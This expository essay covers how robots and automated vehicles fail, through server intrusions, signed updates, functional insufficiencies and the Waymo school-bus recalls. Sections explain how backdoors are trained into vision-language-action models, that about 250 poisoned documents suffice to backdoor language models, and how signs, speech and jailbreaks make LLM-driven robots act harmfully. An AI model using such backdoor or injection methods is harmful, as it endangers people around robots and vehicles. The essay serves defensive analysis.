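The researchers behind both attacks warn that an infected robot could infect others within Bluetooth range. Laflamme's test with two robots in one room showed that this works, but not how fast an infection would spread through a city where most robots are out of each other's range.

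### One intrusion, many machines

Suppose an operator has 1,000 delivery robots, and each has a one in 1,000 chance of breaking down from wear on any given day, independently of the others. One robot fails per day on average. The chance that ten or more fail on the same day is about one in nine million.

Now suppose that wear is no problem, but that an intruder disables all 1,000 robots once every 1,000 days on average. The average is still one failed robot per day, but the ten spare robots that would be ample protection against wear would be almost useless against the intruder. This kind of intrusion is a common-cause failure, caused by an attack on the software that every robot runs or the server that controls them all.

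Recall paperwork suits worn or badly made parts better than software. The American recall form has a field for the percentage of vehicles with the defect, and Fiat Chrysler entered 1%. Such a figure makes sense for a batch of badly cast brackets but is hard to interpret for radios that run the same program.

Attacks on cars through servers are becoming more common. The Polish article *Najsłabszy punkt nowoczesnego auta. Nie znajduje się w samochodzie* (CHIP, 2026) describes a study by Srijita Basu and colleagues of 413 automotive software flaws reported between 2022 and 2024. The share found in phone apps, web services and cloud systems had nearly tripled in a decade.

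Gadget's *Kaspersky exposes car takeover flaw* (2025) describes a security audit in which Kaspersky began with a contractor's public website and found passwords that eventually gave it control of a carmaker's telematics system, which exchanges data with the company's cars. From there the auditors could install modified firmware in a car's communication unit, which gave access to the CAN bus, the engine and the transmission. An attacker could have switched off the engine of a moving car. If we draw the system boundary around the car, the first several steps took place outside it, on computers that the car's designers may not have known about.

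Other server flaws have given less control. Tom's Hardware's *All net-connected vehicles from two major automakers* reports that in early 2026 Shubham Shah and Sam Curry could unlock and start two makers' connected cars in several countries. They could not control the steering, brakes or acceleration, according to Elbalad News' *اختراق السيارات برقم اللوحة فقط*, an Arabic account of the case. In February 2026 Sammy Azdoufal, an engineer who wanted to drive his DJI robot vacuum with a game controller, found that he had access to about 6,700 DJI vacuums. SlashGear's *Security Flaw Lets Tinkerer Accidentally Take Over An Army Of Robot Vacuums* attributes this to poor access controls on the company's servers. A robot vacuum can't do much physical harm, but he could see floor plans and live video from other people's homes.

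A central server also makes repairs faster. According to Elbalad News, the carmaker fixed its servers about two hours after Shah and Curry's report. Volkswagen took 18 months to start sending updates for Bluetooth flaws inside its cars, according to Cybernews' *This Volkswagen EV was hacked to record its driver's conversation*. Researchers had used these flaws to record a conversation and control the heating, wipers and sunroof, though an attacker would have needed to be within Bluetooth range. Volkswagen denies that its customers were ever at risk.

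Researchers found all of these flaws and told the makers, so the cases are weak evidence of how often criminals do the same. Malicious intrusions do happen, though. In 2024, strangers took over Ecovacs robot vacuums in several American homes and shouted insults through the speakers. Attacks may also be getting easier. Mayoral-Vilches, Ayucar-Carbajo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Cybersecurity AI* that AI tools can now automate work that once required deep knowledge of robot software. Mayoral-Vilches has a commercial interest in the subject, but Azdoufal also had help from AI, which is consistent with their claim.

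### Faults planted in data and models

An attacker can also act before the robot is built, by planting misleading examples in the training data or altering a trained model that the developer later downloads. The resulting fault enters during development and stays inside the system boundary, so the attacker doesn't have to break into the finished robot.

A backdoored model behaves normally until it encounters a trigger, such as a particular object on a table. In the simplest version, the attacker trains the model for two goals at once:

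minimise over θ: average of [ L(f(x; θ), y) + L(f(x + t; θ), y*) ]

The first term penalises mistakes on ordinary inputs x, for which y is the correct action. The second penalises any action other than the attacker's chosen action y* when the trigger t is present. A model that keeps both penalties low does well in normal tests, which will probably miss the backdoor. If the trigger appears by chance in one scene in a million, a developer who tests 10,000 scenes has about a 1% chance of encountering it.

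Backdoors work on vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and an instruction into robot motions. In 2025 Xueyang Zhou and colleagues presented BadVLA, an attack on these models. On simulated manipulation tasks, the trigger worked nearly 100% of the time, and performance without it hardly changed. The backdoor also survived further training on other tasks. The attacker in this experiment controls the training process, as a company that trains models for customers would, so the result is stronger evidence about a malicious supplier than about a stranger who adds a few files to a public dataset.

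An outsider may not need many files to poison a model. In 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute used 250 documents to plant a simple backdoor in language models. The number needed was about the same for a model with 600 million parameters and one with 13 billion, although the larger model was trained on far more clean text. The backdoor only made the models produce gibberish, and the figure may not carry over to robot data. But the result suggests that developers can't count on a large dataset to dilute poisoned files.

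Residual tests won't reveal a backdoor either, since the robot moves exactly as its planner ordered.

Provenance checks record where each dataset and model came from and whether it has changed since. The publisher computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the file, and signs it. If anyone alters the file later, it no longer matches the hash. This catches tampering between the publisher and the developer, but a dataset poisoned before publication will still match. Developers can partly address this by recording who contributed each part of the data, which makes it easier to remove one contributor's files after a problem is found. Shrestha and colleagues similarly note that compromised drone parts may be difficult to identify once the drone is on a mission.

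### Instructions in a robot's surroundings

Well-written conventional software keeps commands separate from data. A delivery vehicle's navigation program, for example, might store a street name but would not run it as a command. A language model receives all its input as one stream, including its owner's request, a sign in front of the camera and a voice in the next room. It cannot reliably distinguish which of these has authority, so any of them may work as a command.

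In 2024 Alexander Robey and colleagues tested jailbreaks, inputs that get a language model to ignore its safety rules, on three systems that used language models to control a robot or vehicle. They got all three to plan or carry out harmful actions, with a 100% success rate on their chosen tasks. Their attacker could talk to the robot directly, but in 2025 Luis Burbano and colleagues showed that text placed in the surroundings can be enough. Their signs redirected a simulated self-driving car in up to 82% of attempts and a drone looking for a place to land in up to 68%. A Russian news report, *Взлом? Не, просто поговорили — и робопес Unitree напал на человека* (Antipov, 2026), describes a demonstration at the Black Hat security conference in August 2026 that used only speech to make a Unitree robot dog attack a person.

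Unlike printed patterns that make a camera misread a stop sign, these attacks use text on a sign that the camera reads correctly, as a passer-by would. The error comes later, when the planner treats the text as an order, so a better camera would make the attack more reliable.

The same weakness can cause accidents. If someone on television says to open the door and a robot in the room obeys, the fault is external but nobody meant any harm.

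*Safety in Embodied AI* also describes memory poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the stored experience that a robot uses in later decisions. If the robot stores a false instruction from a sign, for example, the external attack creates an internal fault that remains after the sign is removed.

Obeying only authenticated users stops a stranger from giving a robot orders by voice, but the robot can't ignore all other text and speech. A delivery robot has to respect a sign that closes the pavement, and it should stop if a bystander shouts that there is a child behind it. One compromise is to let anyone make the robot more cautious but only its owner make it less cautious, although an attacker could then still halt it at any time.

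### Authenticated messages and signed updates

Some robots accept commands without a password. INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2026) lists three serious flaws in a four-legged robot that armed forces use. According to Modern Robotics, one flaw let anyone on the robot's own Wi-Fi steer it and trigger its emergency stop without logging in. No fix was available when INCIBE published the advisory.

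On a CAN bus, the sender can authenticate a message by adding a tag that it computes from the message and a secret key. The receiver recomputes the tag and ignores the message if the two tags differ. The message also needs a counter, or an attacker could record a genuine braking command and send it again later.

A message in the original CAN format carries at most eight bytes of data, which leaves little room for an authentication tag. A three-byte tag, for example, has 2²⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible values. An attacker who guesses 1,000 times a second would need about 4.7 hours on average to get one false message accepted, and the receiver could raise an alarm long before that.

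An attacker who takes over a controller can use its keys. If all the controllers share one key, a compromised radio can produce a valid authentication tag for a braking command. Using separate keys for different kinds of message prevents this, but a compromised cruise control can still send authenticated requests to brake. Authentication shows that the sender holds the right key, but an attacker may control the sender.

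Signed updates protect the firmware in a similar way. The maker signs each update with a private key that never leaves its premises, and the machine checks the signature with a public key, which can't create new signatures. If the Jeep's bus chip had made this check, it would probably have rejected the modified firmware. Encrypting updates doesn't replace signing them. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-1442* (2026) reports that Unitree encrypted its updates with key material that an attacker could obtain and use to alter an update that the robot would still accept. It also reports that there was no publicly documented way to get such an update onto a robot.

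Signatures don't help if the attacker steals the private key or works for the maker. A machine also needs to refuse old versions, since a genuine but outdated update may contain a flaw that has since become public. The maker also has to issue updates that fix known flaws. Modern Robotics describes a database of 255 published flaws in robots, of which only 127 had confirmed evidence of a fix.

### Separation and proof

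Taking over the Jeep's radio would have been much less useful to an attacker if the radio had not shared a bus with the steering. In many newer cars, a gateway between the entertainment system and the driving controls passes on only certain kinds of message.

Factories can also keep robots on a separate network from office computers. TechRadar's *Vulnerable robot controllers could threaten worker safety* describes a 2026 flaw that let anyone who could reach a certain network port take over Universal Robots' industrial robots. The company replied that its robots aren't meant to be directly accessible from the internet, but an infected office computer could still reach them if it shared their network. US authorities knew of no actual attacks.

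The software that enforces separation may have bugs of its own. Formal verification replaces some testing with mathematical proof. DARPA, the US military's research agency, tried this in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme. One test vehicle was Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly without a pilot. Engineers rebuilt its mission computer around seL4, a small operating-system kernel with a computer-checked proof that the code does what its specification requires. The kernel keeps programs in separate compartments that can communicate only through approved channels.

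In 2015 DARPA gave a team of professional attackers access to one part of the helicopter's computer system and six weeks to break out. They failed to disrupt the flight controls. This is better evidence than most security tests provide, because the attackers started with access that a real intruder would first have to gain. But six weeks with one team can't rule out every attack, so the case for the design also depends on the proof.

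The proof covers only a kernel of roughly 9,000 lines, took about 20 person-years and assumes that the processor works correctly. A self-driving car runs millions of lines, though most can stay unproven if they are isolated in compartments where they can do no harm. Learned software is harder still to prove correct, because nobody can write an exact specification of what a pedestrian looks like. The planner also needs permission to command the motors, so if a misleading sign fools it, the kernel will correctly deliver the harmful command that results.

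### Limits that hold whatever the planner asks

A separate safety controller can enforce a limit on speed or force without having to identify the source of a command, so it works equally well against an intruder, a backdoor, a misleading sign and an ordinary bug. Xing and colleagues note that language models in robots often pass their plans to another program in a structured format for execution. That handover is a convenient place to check the plan against such limits.

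Limiting a 50-kilogram delivery robot to 1.5 metres per second instead of 6 reduces its maximum kinetic energy from 900 joules to about 56, so a collision is much less likely to injure anyone. The limit has to run on hardware that the main computer can't reprogram. It also needs its own measurement of speed, because an attacker could otherwise report a false one. A speed limit doesn't prevent other harms, such as a robot unlocking a door for a burglar or blocking a fire exit.

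Limits are much weaker for cars, which need powerful brakes and steering to drive safely. Suppose a safety controller caps sideways acceleration at 3 metres per second squared, a firm but ordinary turn. A car in the middle of a typical lane has about 0.9 metres to spare on each side. Under a malicious command that stays within the cap, it reaches the edge of the lane in

t = √(2 × 0.9 / 3) ≈ 0.8 seconds

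A much lower cap would prevent the car from swerving around a child. To block only the dangerous turns, the safety controller would have to know where the lane and the child are, which requires its own state estimate.

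## Failures in which nothing is broken and nobody attacks

The state estimate that such a safety controller needs can be wrong even when every part of the vehicle works as designed and nobody is interfering with it. Low sun can blind a camera, or the software may have no rule for the vehicle's situation. These failures need their own methods, because replacing worn parts or keeping out intruders would not prevent them.

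### Glare and a missed pedestrian

ISO 21448 is an international standard on hazards that arise from what a road vehicle is designed to do, rather than from a malfunction. Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2023), in *STEAM & MoSAFE*, explain its terms. A functional insufficiency can be an insufficiency of specification, where the designers asked for the wrong behaviour or left something out, for example by specifying braking that is too gentle. It can also be a performance insufficiency, where a component doesn't do its job well enough, such as an object detector that misses too many obstacles. A triggering condition is the combination of circumstances that activates an insufficiency and leads to hazardous behaviour.

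Avizienis and colleagues define a fault broadly as the judged cause of an error, so an insufficiency is also a fault. Studies that compare faults with insufficiencies use "fault" more narrowly, to mean something that makes a part or program depart from its specification.

Suppose a car drives towards a low sun while a pedestrian crosses the road ahead. Glare washes out part of the camera image, and the detector, which works well at noon, misses the pedestrian. The planner treats the road as empty and doesn't brake. The insufficiency is the detector's poor performance at low contrast, and the glare and the pedestrian together are the triggering condition. The missed detection is the error, and the lack of braking is the hazardous behaviour. That behaviour causes harm only if someone is in the car's path and doesn't get out of the way in time.

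A single missed detection rarely matters. Suppose the car is travelling at 30 miles per hour, processes ten images a second and brakes at 6 metres per second squared. It needs about 15 metres to stop, so if the pedestrian is 40 metres away, it can travel 25 metres, or about 1.9 seconds, before it has to brake. The car hits her only if the detector misses her in 19 images in a row. If each miss had a probability of 10% and the misses were independent, this would practically never happen. But glare can last for several seconds. If it raises the probability of each miss to 90%, the chance of 19 misses in a row is 0.9¹⁹ ≈ 14%.

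A detector's average accuracy is therefore a poor measure of how dangerous it is. Czarnecki and Kuwajima propose describing hazardous errors as patterns over time, such as the total time an obstacle goes undetected as the car approaches. They also distinguish conditions that affect the sensors from those that affect the harm. The colour of a pedestrian's coat may make her harder to detect but doesn't make the collision worse. A slippery road makes the collision more likely without changing the detector's output, so tests that vary only the camera images will miss conditions like this.

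A satellite signal bouncing off an office block, one of the four causes of the 10-metre position error, also belongs here. The reflection is the triggering condition, and the insufficiency is the receiver's inability to tell a reflected signal from a direct one.

### A specification made of examples

Engineers can specify a brake pump by stating the pressure it must reach and how quickly. They can't define a pedestrian that exactly, so they train a pedestrian detector on labelled pictures. A million pictures give it the correct answer for a million cases, and its behaviour in all other cases depends on how it generalises. If it misses someone in a dinosaur costume, it has violated no written requirement, and an engineer won't find a faulty line of code.

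There are also far more uncovered cases than covered ones. If a street scene has just 12 properties that matter, such as the light, the weather and the pedestrian's posture, and each can take four values, there are 4¹², or about 16.8 million, combinations. A million pictures couldn't include them all, and real scenes have many more than 12 properties.

A planner could slow down whenever a detector was unsure, but a classifier can be very confident and wrong. It usually computes a score s for each class and converts the scores into numbers that look like probabilities:

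pᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

Suppose a classifier knows only pedestrians, cyclists and cars, and a camera shows it a fallen tree. If the scores for these classes are 6, 1 and 0, the formula gives "pedestrian" a probability of 99%. The formula only compares the known classes with each other, so the tree can get a high probability for "pedestrian" without looking much like one, as long as it looks even less like a cyclist or a car.

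In 2019 Matthias Hein and colleagues proved that, for a common type of network, multiplying almost any input by a large enough number pushes the network's confidence in some class towards 100%. Pixels have a maximum value, so the proof doesn't apply directly to camera images, but it does show that such networks don't automatically become less confident as inputs become stranger.

### Evidence from disengagement reports

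A disengagement occurs when control passes from the driving software to a human test driver. California requires companies that test self-driving cars on its roads to report disengagements every year. In *Hands Off the Wheel in Autonomous Vehicles* (2018), Banerjee, Jha and colleagues analysed 5,328 disengagements from September 2014 to November 2016. The 144 cars, from 12 manufacturers, had driven 1,116,605 miles. They used software to sort the reports by their wording and attributed 64% of disengagements to machine learning (about 44% involved perception and 20% planning and control). Problems with hardware and ordinary software accounted for 33.6%.

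The 64% figure seems to be based on only about a quarter of the data. The published breakdown covers five manufacturers, but the totals exclude Tesla because most of its reports didn't fit any category. The other four reported 1,431 disengagements, and their individual percentages imply that 921 of these, or 64%, involved machine learning. The causes also differ greatly among the four. Hardware and ordinary software caused 83% of Volkswagen's disengagements and 12% of Delphi's.

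Machine-learning problems aren't quite the same as insufficiencies either. Banerjee and colleagues put rain and sun glare in the perception category, which fits the definition in ISO 21448. But they also count cases where the test driver took over because of a "recklessly behaving road user", and the car may have done nothing wrong in some of them.

Fu, Seemann and colleagues (2024), in *Characterization and Mitigation of Insufficiencies in Automated Driving Systems*, explicitly distinguish insufficiencies from faults. They classified over 2,500 disengagements from California's 2021 reports and found that insufficiencies caused about five times as many as faults did. Hanselaar, Silvas and colleagues (2023), in *The Safety Shell*, attribute 69% to insufficiencies and 14% to faults, but they take these figures from the same analysis, so the two papers aren't independent evidence. Fu and colleagues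 counted a fault only when a report clearly claimed one, which may understate faults. They also say that companies' descriptions are often ambiguous.

To supplement the reports, Fu and colleagues watched 32 public videos of road tests from nine brands, a little over ten hours in all. They compared the street with the car's display of its surroundings and plans. They found 71 situations with an insufficiency, such as a missed object or a strange route. Of these, 62 could have led to a collision or another hazard if the driver hadn't intervened or other people had behaved differently. The displays showed no sign of an internal fault in any of these situations. Because people choose which videos to publish, the sample can't show how often such situations occur.

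Together, these studies are good evidence that insufficiencies were the main reason test drivers took over. They are weaker evidence about accidents, since a cautious driver may take over when no accident would have happened. They are also several years old, and none covers a large driverless fleet.

### Robot arms that fail without breaking

For robots that run vision-language-action models, the evidence comes mostly from laboratories. Yu and Qiu (2026), in *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101*, tested three such models and ACT, an older kind of learned controller, on a cheap table-top arm. They trained each on 100 human demonstrations per task, then ran 20 trials of each model on each task, 320 in total. The tasks were to move a pen from left to right, put a pink block on a plate and remove the other blocks, pack snacks into a box, and insert a pen into a holder.

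Each failure column below gives the share of a model's failed trials in which that problem occurred. The last column gives the share of intermediate failures from which the robot recovered without help.

| Model | Successes (of 80) | Unstable grasp | Repetition loop | State mismatch | Misalignment | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | 27 | 94% | 92% | 98% | 15% | 6% |
| SmolVLA | 26 | 93% | 94% | 70% | 7% | 3% |
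| Wall-X | 41 | 100% | 100% | 62% | 0% | 21% |
| π0.5 | 45 | 91% | 91% | 46% | 14% | 31% |

In a state mismatch, the robot acts on a wrong assumption about the task, for example by moving as if it were carrying an object it failed to pick up. This resembles a lost vehicle's wrong state estimate x̂. In a repetition loop, the robot repeats movements without making progress.

Yu and Qiu write that they assigned each failed trial one main cause, but the shares for ACT add up to 300%, so they must have counted many trials under several headings. That makes it hard to tell which problem came first. If a robot loses its grip and also repeats a bad movement, the repetition may have caused the slip or been an attempt to recover from it.

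The arm was evidently in working order, since every model moved the pen successfully in at least 70% of trials. With the same arm, the four models together sorted the blocks correctly in only three of 80 trials. But the arm's loose joints and imprecise motors are performance insufficiencies of the hardware, and a better arm would probably drop fewer things, so it would be wrong to attribute all of the failures to the learned models.

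Sorting such failures by hand is slow. In *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs*, Gupta, Ciftci and Bansal (2025) used a vision-language model to explain why robots failed in recordings of kitchen tasks, then a language model to group the explanations. They also used a language model to compare the explanations with an expert's, and 76% matched for simulated failures but only 57% for failures of a real robot. An engineer who relied on such a system to choose repairs would often fix the wrong thing.

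### Waymo and the school buses

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and wait until it has finished loading. In autumn 2025, some of Waymo's driverless cars slowed or stopped for such buses and then drove past them. Waymo recalled the software of 3,067 vehicles in December. The company explains in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that its software has a feature to keep cars from obstructing "priority vehicles", which include public buses and school buses. When a car was waiting for a school bus, the software could classify the car as an obstruction and move it out of the way by driving on.

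The feature already existed, but the behaviour appeared only with a software release dated 20 August 2025, which changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. Waymo's first known case was on 22 September. The sensors worked throughout, and there were no collisions. Waymo entered 100% as the share of vehicles with the defect, whereas Fiat Chrysler had entered 1% on the same line of the form. Waymo updated every car between 5 and 17 November, so that moving out of the way no longer takes priority over staying stopped for a school bus.

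This could be an ordinary software fault or either kind of insufficiency. If Waymo's requirements already ranked waiting for a school bus above keeping out of its way, and the program didn't follow them, it was an ordinary software fault. If the requirements didn't rank the two, it was an insufficiency of specification. If the requirements and the code were both right, but the new prediction method incorrectly predicted what a bus with its stop arm out would do, it was a performance insufficiency.

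Waymo's description of the remedy best fits an insufficiency of specification, since the update changed which of two duties comes first. The gap may have existed without causing the behaviour until the new predictions indicated more often that the cars were in the way. But the description is too short to settle this. Investigators would need recordings of the encounters and the requirements as they stood before 20 August. They could replay each recording through the old and new software and check whether each version recognised the bus and detected its lights and stop arm, and what it predicted the bus would do. Swapping only the prediction method would show whether that change was enough to cause the behaviour.

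The recalled behaviour didn't account for every violation. CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025) reports that Waymo had received 20 citations in Austin by 1 December but linked only 12 to that behaviour. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), the Austin school district counted five more incidents in November after Waymo said it had updated the software. In January, a car passed a school bus after a remote agent wrongly told it that the bus's signals were off. The NTSB is examining that case. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that the road-safety regulator opened an inquiry in November 2026 into whether the remedy had worked, because most of the incidents had happened after it.

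These later cases may well have another cause. In January the car had to request confirmation of whether the bus had active signals, which suggests that it couldn't determine this on its own. School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo’s Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) mentions that Waymo was working with the school district on tests of how stop-arm lights look in different conditions. (The headline is premature, because the NTSB hasn't yet determined the probable cause.) If the cars sometimes fail to recognise the lights, that is a performance insufficiency, and changing the cars' priorities wouldn't help.

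A later recall is similar. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo reports that on faster roads its cars might slow down but not stop after detecting a lane that was possibly too flooded to cross. The detection worked, so the insufficiency was probably in the response the designers had specified.

### Whether a misleading sticker is an attack

A printed pattern that makes a car misread a stop sign is harder to categorize, because someone made it on purpose but it works only because the classifier has a weakness.

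When a pattern stuck on a sign misleads a car, security researchers usually call it an attack, because somebody designed, tested and placed the pattern for that purpose. The pattern may also be too specific to occur by accident.

Safety engineers can reply that the classifier would be just as wrong if the same marks came from rust, graffiti or shadows. Similar errors do happen by chance. In 2020 a driver filmed a Tesla mistaking a Burger King sign for a stop sign. In 2019 Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published a collection of unaltered photographs that image classifiers get wrong, often with high confidence. One well-known network classified only about 2% of them correctly. The collection shows that classifiers can fail without an attacker, but not how often this matters, because Hendrycks and colleagues chose difficult photographs.

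The sticker and the weakness are separate faults, just as an exploit and the unchecked buffer it uses are. The sticker is an attack. The weakness is a vulnerability and also an insufficiency, and it existed before anybody made the sticker. Classifying the event only as an attack or only as an insufficiency omits one of the two faults.

The name still affects how an assessor estimates the likelihood of a failure. Suppose a fleet passes a million stop signs a day, and accidental marks fool the classifier once in every 100 million passes, or once every 100 days. Now suppose that once a year somebody puts a working sticker on a sign for one day, and the fleet passes it 200 times. That causes 200 failures a year, about 55 times as many as the accidental marks. An assessor can estimate the rate of accidental failures from recorded driving, but the rate of sticker failures depends on how many people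 want to fool the classifier and how easy it is, and it could change overnight if somebody published a printable pattern.

The repair to the model may be the same in both cases. A developer can add altered signs to the training data, or check each detection against a map of stop sign locations. But the developer needs to test the repair differently in each case. If it removes 90% of the patterns that fool the classifier, accidental failures might fall by about 90%, but an attacker would look for a pattern among the remaining 10%.

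### Operating limits and scenario tests

The simplest way to deal with a triggering condition is to exclude it from the operational design domain, the set of conditions in which a developer has designed a vehicle to drive itself, such as certain streets, speeds and weather. If glare causes trouble, the operator can keep the cars off roads that run towards the sun at dawn and dusk, even without knowing why the detector fails. The Austin school district asked Waymo for a limit of this kind, to keep its cars off the roads around schools while pupils were arriving and leaving.

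Regulators can impose such limits too. NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026) acknowledges a Waymo recall that covered 3,871 vehicles. California then barred the company's cars from its freeways in November, according to the Albanian news site Albeu's *SHBA-ja heton Waymo-n pasi robotaksitë dyshohet se nuk ndalojnë pranë autobusëve shkollorë* (2026).

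A limit works only if the vehicle can detect that it is about to exceed it. Of the 16 types of wrong output that Fu and colleagues list, three are wrong judgements about the weather, the road or the traffic. A car that mistakes heavy rain for drizzle will keep using a camera that is no longer reliable. Limits also can't remove ordinary situations, such as encounters with school buses, from the domain without making the vehicle much less useful.

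Developers test many scenarios to find the remaining insufficiencies, but rare situations are too varied for a test programme to cover. If there are 10,000 kinds of rare situation and each occurs once in 10 million miles on average, a car will meet one of them about every 1,000 miles. A test programme of 10 million miles would still miss about 3,700 of the kinds. Hanselaar and colleagues point out that even a published improvement to pedestrian detection misses a partly hidden pedestrian in the first figure of the paper that presents it.

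Testing can also show whether a known problem is gone, given enough encounters. To be 95% confident that a car illegally passes fewer than one stopped school bus in 1,000, a tester needs about 3,000 encounters without a violation. Waymo told Reuters that it had received no citations since March 2026. That is encouraging, but schools were closed for part of that time, and a violation leads to a citation only if somebody records it. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, counts two failed fixes and asks how anyone outside the company could check the next one. He roughly estimates that the cars were perhaps ten times worse than human drivers at stopping for school buses, although Waymo had said that its November update made them better than human drivers.

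### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

The vehicle can also check whether an image resembles the detector's training data before relying on its output. The simplest version of this check treats low confidence as a warning, so it misses the fallen tree that the classifier labelled a pedestrian with 99% confidence.

More elaborate methods learn what normal images look like and flag new ones that seem improbable, but they can fail badly. In 2018 Eric Nalisnick and colleagues trained such models on small photographs of animals and vehicles, and the models rated pictures of house numbers as more probable than those photographs. Later methods do better, but they are still weaker when unfamiliar images differ only subtly from familiar ones, as they often do on a road.

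False alarms limit how a vehicle can use such a warning. A camera that takes ten images a second produces 36,000 an hour. Suppose one in 10,000 is unfamiliar, and a detector catches 95% of those but also flags 1% of normal images. It will raise about three correct alarms an hour and 360 false ones. Requiring several alarms in a row reduces false alarms, but by less than it would if errors in successive images were independent.

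A system can also respond wrongly to a familiar input. Waymo's cars had presumably encountered thousands of school buses, so a test for unfamiliar images would probably not have stopped them from driving on.

### Diverse channels and safety layers

Radar isn't affected by sunlight, so a car that combines it with a camera may still brake for the pedestrian in the glare. Fu and colleagues tested whether entire driving programs can compensate for each other's errors in the same way. They ran Apollo, Autoware.Auto and openpilot in the same simulated traffic and found 42 wrong outputs, nine each from Apollo and Autoware.Auto and 24 from openpilot. Apollo was the most capable overall, but it detected one fast cyclist only after he had crossed the car's path, while Autoware.Auto tracked him as soon as he reached the crossroads.

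This shows that different programs have different gaps, at least in 11 simulated scenarios. A fixed script drove the simulated car and nothing switched between the programs, so the results don't show whether a car could make use of these differences. When two programs disagree during a supervised test, the human driver can judge which is right, but as Hanselaar and colleagues note, a driverless car needs some other rule for choosing between them.

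Runtime safety layers check the planner's choices while the vehicle drives. In Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of rules from the company Mobileye, a car must keep at least this distance from the car in front:

d = v₁ρ + ½aρ² + (v₁ + aρ)² / 2b₁ − v₂² / 2b₂

Here v₁ is the speed of the car behind, v₂ is the speed of the car in front, and ρ is the reaction time. The car behind might accelerate at up to a during that time, and then brakes at b₁ or more, while the car in front brakes at b₂ at most. With both cars at 30 miles per hour, a reaction time of half a second, and a, b₁ and b₂ at 2, 4 and 8 metres per second squared, d is about 22 metres. If the planner's output would bring the car closer than that, the safety layer makes the car brake.

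The rule protects against a bad plan but not against a missed object, because the formula needs the position and speed of the car in front. Some designs therefore give the safety layer its own, simpler perception. This can catch objects that the main system misses, but it also adds false alarms. If the second system detects an object that isn't there, the car brakes hard, and Hanselaar and colleagues point out that stopping in the fast lane of a motorway isn't safe. Their design, the Safety Shell, compares several complete driving systems and switches between them, so the car doesn't always have to make an emergency stop when their outputs differ. They report that it was at least as safe as the alternatives and kept the car driving itself more often, but they have shown this only in numerical simulations.

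Developers of general-purpose robot models have focused less on such layers. *The Embodiment Gap in Robot Foundation Models* (Domae, Shirai and colleagues, 2026) sorts 21 systems and groups of methods by the main work remaining before they can run on a new robot, and places none under safety and recovery. Domae and colleagues take this as a sign that stopping safely and recovering haven't yet become central research goals, not that anyone has solved them. Stopping is easier for an arm on a table than for a car on a motorway, but the robot first has to detect that something has gone wrong. In 130 of the 181 failed trials in Yu and Qiu's experiment, the robot carried on from a wrong assumption about what it had already done.

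## Failures with several causes

A sticker that fools a sign classifier works only because the classifier has a weakness, so the failure has both an external and an internal cause. If every attack exploits a weakness in this way, sorting failures into attacks and internal faults seems pointless, because every attack would belong in both groups.

### The argument from vulnerability

The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

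1. An external fault does harm only through a vulnerability.
2. A vulnerability is an internal fault.
3. So every failure under attack also has an internal source.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and many well-known attacks fit it. For example, the Jeep's radio accepted modified firmware, and Unitree's robots all shared one key.

Avizienis and colleagues waver on the first premise, that attacks need a vulnerability. If attacks only "usually" need one, the argument applies only to most attacks.

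Suppose someone uses a crane to drop a two-tonne concrete block on a delivery robot. If we counted the robot's weak shell as a vulnerability, we would have to call every machine of finite strength faulty, because a stronger shell would still give way under a bigger block. "Fault" would then no longer mean something we can expect an engineer to remove.

It makes more sense to count a weakness as a fault only if the machine should have withstood what happened to it. Avizienis and colleagues describe a specification that lists the kinds of fault to expect and the environment in which the system will be used. If the specification requires the robot to stay upright when a passer-by pushes it with 200 newtons, and it falls over at 150, it has a vulnerability. No reasonable specification would require the robot to withstand the concrete block, so in that case it had no vulnerability and the first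 premise is false.

The specification may be incomplete. If nobody who specified a robot for city pavements considered that it might be pushed, the robot is vulnerable to a push even if it meets every written requirement. Whether a vulnerability exists therefore depends on what it would have been reasonable to require, and people can disagree about that.

The second premise is true by definition, but it depends on where we draw the system boundary. Ordinary GPS signals carry no proof of their origin. That weakness is in the satellite system, so it is external to a delivery vehicle. The vehicle's internal weakness is that it accepts those signals without checking them. Some supposed vulnerabilities are also useful features. The Jeep's steering accepted commands from the bus because parking assistance required it, so the fault is better described as the missing check on who sent the command.

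The argument seems to work because it uses "vulnerability" in two senses. If the word means any property that allows harm, the first premise is true, but the second implies that every machine is faulty. If it means a property that the developers should have removed, the second premise is reasonable, but the first is false in cases of overwhelming force.

A bug can cause a failure on its own, even when something external triggers it. The coordinate bug stays dormant until the vehicle enters a certain district, but the streets there aren't a fault, because a delivery vehicle should be able to cope with ordinary streets. A spoofed signal is a fault, so a successful attack usually involves at least two faults, one external and one internal.

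At most, the original argument shows that a failure can have internal and external sources at once. Each fault would still lie on one side of a given boundary. Avizienis and colleagues note that system failures often turn out to come from several coexisting faults. An investigator can therefore label each contributing fault without forcing the whole failure into one class.

### The cause worth acting on

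When a failure has several causes, a classification can identify the one worth acting on, which depends on who is acting. A complete list of faults is of limited use to someone who can change only one of them.

The designer of the spoofed delivery vehicle can't stop the spoofer, so the most useful cause for her to identify is the estimator's reliance on satellite signals. The operator can't redesign the estimator before tomorrow's deliveries, but he can keep the vehicles away from the transmitter. A court asks who broke a duty, and may hold the spoofer responsible even if a software change would be the cheapest way to prevent a repeat.

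Whether a particular change would have prevented the failure is still a question of fact, even if the answer is hard to establish. The purpose of the analysis only determines which of the effective changes to pick. People may bias that choice by favoring changes that someone else has to make.

### The San Francisco blackout

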